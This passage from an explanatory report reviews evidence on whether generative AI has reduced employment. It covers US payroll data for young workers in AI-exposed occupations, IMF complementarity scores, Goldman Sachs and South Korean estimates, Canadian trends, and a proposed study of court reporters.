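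However, individual occupations can shift these averages substantially because every occupation is weighted equally. Employment of fashion and other models rose by 131%, and without them the high-risk average would be about −6%. The number of roofers' helpers fell by 42%, which chatbots are unlikely to have caused. Broady and colleagues describe the employment changes without attributing them to AI.

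### Young workers in payroll records

The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of these young workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

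Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, which fits the hiring result from the household survey, but didn't push them out of those jobs at a higher rate.

The size of the gap depends on what the researchers adjust for. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018.

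| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and leaving out technology firms makes little difference. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. The lower estimate is better if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates. But generative AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

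The timing also makes AI a more plausible cause of the later decline in exposed jobs than of the earlier one. Economic Innovation Group's *The Trouble with Timing* (2026) points out that nearly half of the fall for young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Few employers could have reorganised their work by then. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that 13 of the 30 points they have since lost relative to unexposed jobs only reversed that boom. But the shortfall kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

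Nearly all of these results compare jobs by their exposure to AI, but a few details bear on human requirements. Bank tellers and receptionists can't work from home, yet their jobs are highly exposed. Among jobs that can't be done remotely, employment of young workers also grew more slowly in the more exposed ones. Having to work on site evidently didn't protect those jobs, perhaps because the work itself isn't manual.

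The Census Bureau's yearly household survey gives more support to the idea that human requirements protect jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, in professional services, information and finance, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 21 points behind that in the least exposed. In education, health and public administration, it moved 25 points ahead. Many jobs in those sectors require a licence or contact with patients and pupils, so a protective effect would produce this pattern. But the ADP records show exposed jobs 7 points behind in the same sectors, and changes to the Census Bureau's survey weights account for about 13 of the 25 points. Public spending could also have kept those sectors hiring.

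Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education. Their measure of tacit knowledge includes coaching people and resolving conflicts, which are interpersonal, and mechanical knowledge, which is useful in physical work. It also includes the experience and training a job requires, so personal contact may have had nothing to do with the result.

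Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude users mostly had the model do whole tasks, and didn't fall consistently where they mostly worked with it. An occupation may be in the first group because nothing about it requires a person or because the software is good enough, and the records don't show which.

### Exposed jobs with high and low complementarity

The IMF's complementarity score allows a fairer test, because researchers can use it to divide highly exposed jobs into those that AI is likely to support and those it could replace. Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, an IMF study of US local labour markets. They compared areas where employers had begun to ask for AI skills with areas where they had done so less or not at all.

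Jaumotte and colleagues found that each extra percentage point in the share of job postings asking for AI skills was associated with 6.3% lower employment five years later in exposed jobs with low complementarity. The share rose by 0.57 points, so the predicted loss is 3.6%. They found no significant effect for exposed jobs with high complementarity. Between 2019 and 2023, vacancies for low-complementarity jobs also grew more slowly in areas where more firms had adopted AI. Wages barely responded, apart from a modest dip in low-complementarity jobs after two to three years.

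This is the best available evidence that something about these jobs protects them, but it has several weaknesses. The result was significant for one group and not for the other, which doesn't prove that the groups differ. In the first and third years, employment was also 4–5% lower in jobs with *little* exposure, so the areas may have differed in ways unrelated to what AI can do. The five-year follow-up was published in January 2026, so it must have begun before ChatGPT existed, when demand for AI skills was mostly demand for specialists who built AI systems.

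Another problem is that the score includes a training component. Adjusting for education halves the gap in the ADP data, so education could explain much of the IMF result too. Researchers could check this by recalculating the score without the training component.

Goldman Sachs combined the IMF score with its own measure of displacement risk. It estimates that AI reduced US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the year to April 2026 and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. That net figure includes a gain of about 9,000 jobs a month where AI supports workers, which implies a loss of about 25,000 a month where it replaces them. The net loss over the year was only about 0.12% of US jobs, and Goldman Sachs thinks the true loss is smaller because its estimate leaves out some offsetting growth, such as hiring to build data centres. Morgan Stanley, which sorted jobs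 by exposure, also put the effect on unemployment at no more than 0.1 points, according to Axios' *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up* (2026).

However, the two groups in the Goldman analysis also differ in how exposed they are to AI. According to Fortune (2026), a job has a high risk of replacement if AI can handle most of its core tasks. It has a high potential for support if AI can handle only some of them and the job still requires judgement, physical presence or expertise. The difference between 9,000 jobs gained and 25,000 lost therefore reflects both human requirements and exposure.

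South Korea's central bank compared sectors that are highly exposed to AI. The Asia Business Daily reports that young people's employment fell by an average of 15% in sectors with low complementarity and by about 9% in those with high complementarity. It didn't fall in health care, education or air transport, which all employ many people whose work requires a licence. On these figures, human requirements reduced job losses in most sectors but didn't prevent them. But the sectors also differ in many other ways, and demand for health care was probably growing anyway.

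The bank's later results cover only exposure to AI. Young people held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than in July 2022, and 94% of that loss was in highly exposed industries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment*. South Korea's youth population is also shrinking every year, which must account for some of the fall.

The evidence for a protective effect is weaker in Canada. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of jobs' exposure to AI or complementarity with it. Growth was weaker for younger and less educated workers. Protection may still affect how fast employment grows. As in the United States, job postings look worse than employment. The Future Skills Centre (2025) analysed 13 million Canadian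 postings and found that those for highly automatable jobs had declined since 2022.

### A study that could decide the matter

The most convincing study would compare people in the same occupation who work under different rules. Court reporters are a good candidate because software can do as much of their work in one US state as in another, but some courts are allowed to record hearings electronically while others must use a stenographer. Researchers could track the number of reporters per hearing in both kinds of court, starting several years before transcription software became good. If that number then fell mainly where recording was allowed, that would be strong evidence that requiring a stenographer protected jobs.

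The study would need records from every employer, with workers' ages and occupations, because surveys have too few people in any one occupation. It should count everyone who helps produce a transcript, so that replacing a reporter with a cheaper typist isn't counted as a job lost to AI. It should also record hours and pay, since a court could keep its reporters but give them less work.

States don't choose their rules at random, though. Los Angeles allowed more recording because it was short of reporters, so if it has fewer reporters than other places, the shortage may be the cause rather than the rule. Utah's temporary waivers suggest a way around this problem. A state could let AI renew prescriptions in some counties a year or two before others, choosing the order by lottery so that the counties differ only by chance at the start. Researchers could then see whether clinics in the early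 counties employed fewer people than clinics in the later ones.

Personal contact and physical work are harder to test in this way, because no authority can impose or remove them. For personal contact, researchers could use job advertisements from before November 2022 to separate employers whose staff met clients in person from those whose staff dealt with them by phone or email. Insurance agents and financial advisers would be good occupations to study, since each includes both kinds of work. A test of physical work will have to wait until robots are cheap enough for some employers to realistically choose between them and human workers.

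The results would also help to separate the three views of human requirements. If the gap between protected and unprotected workers persisted as the software improved, that would suggest the protection is lasting, and if the gap closed, that it is temporary. The researchers should report both the number of courts that still employ a reporter and the total number of reporters, because the first could hold steady while the second fell.
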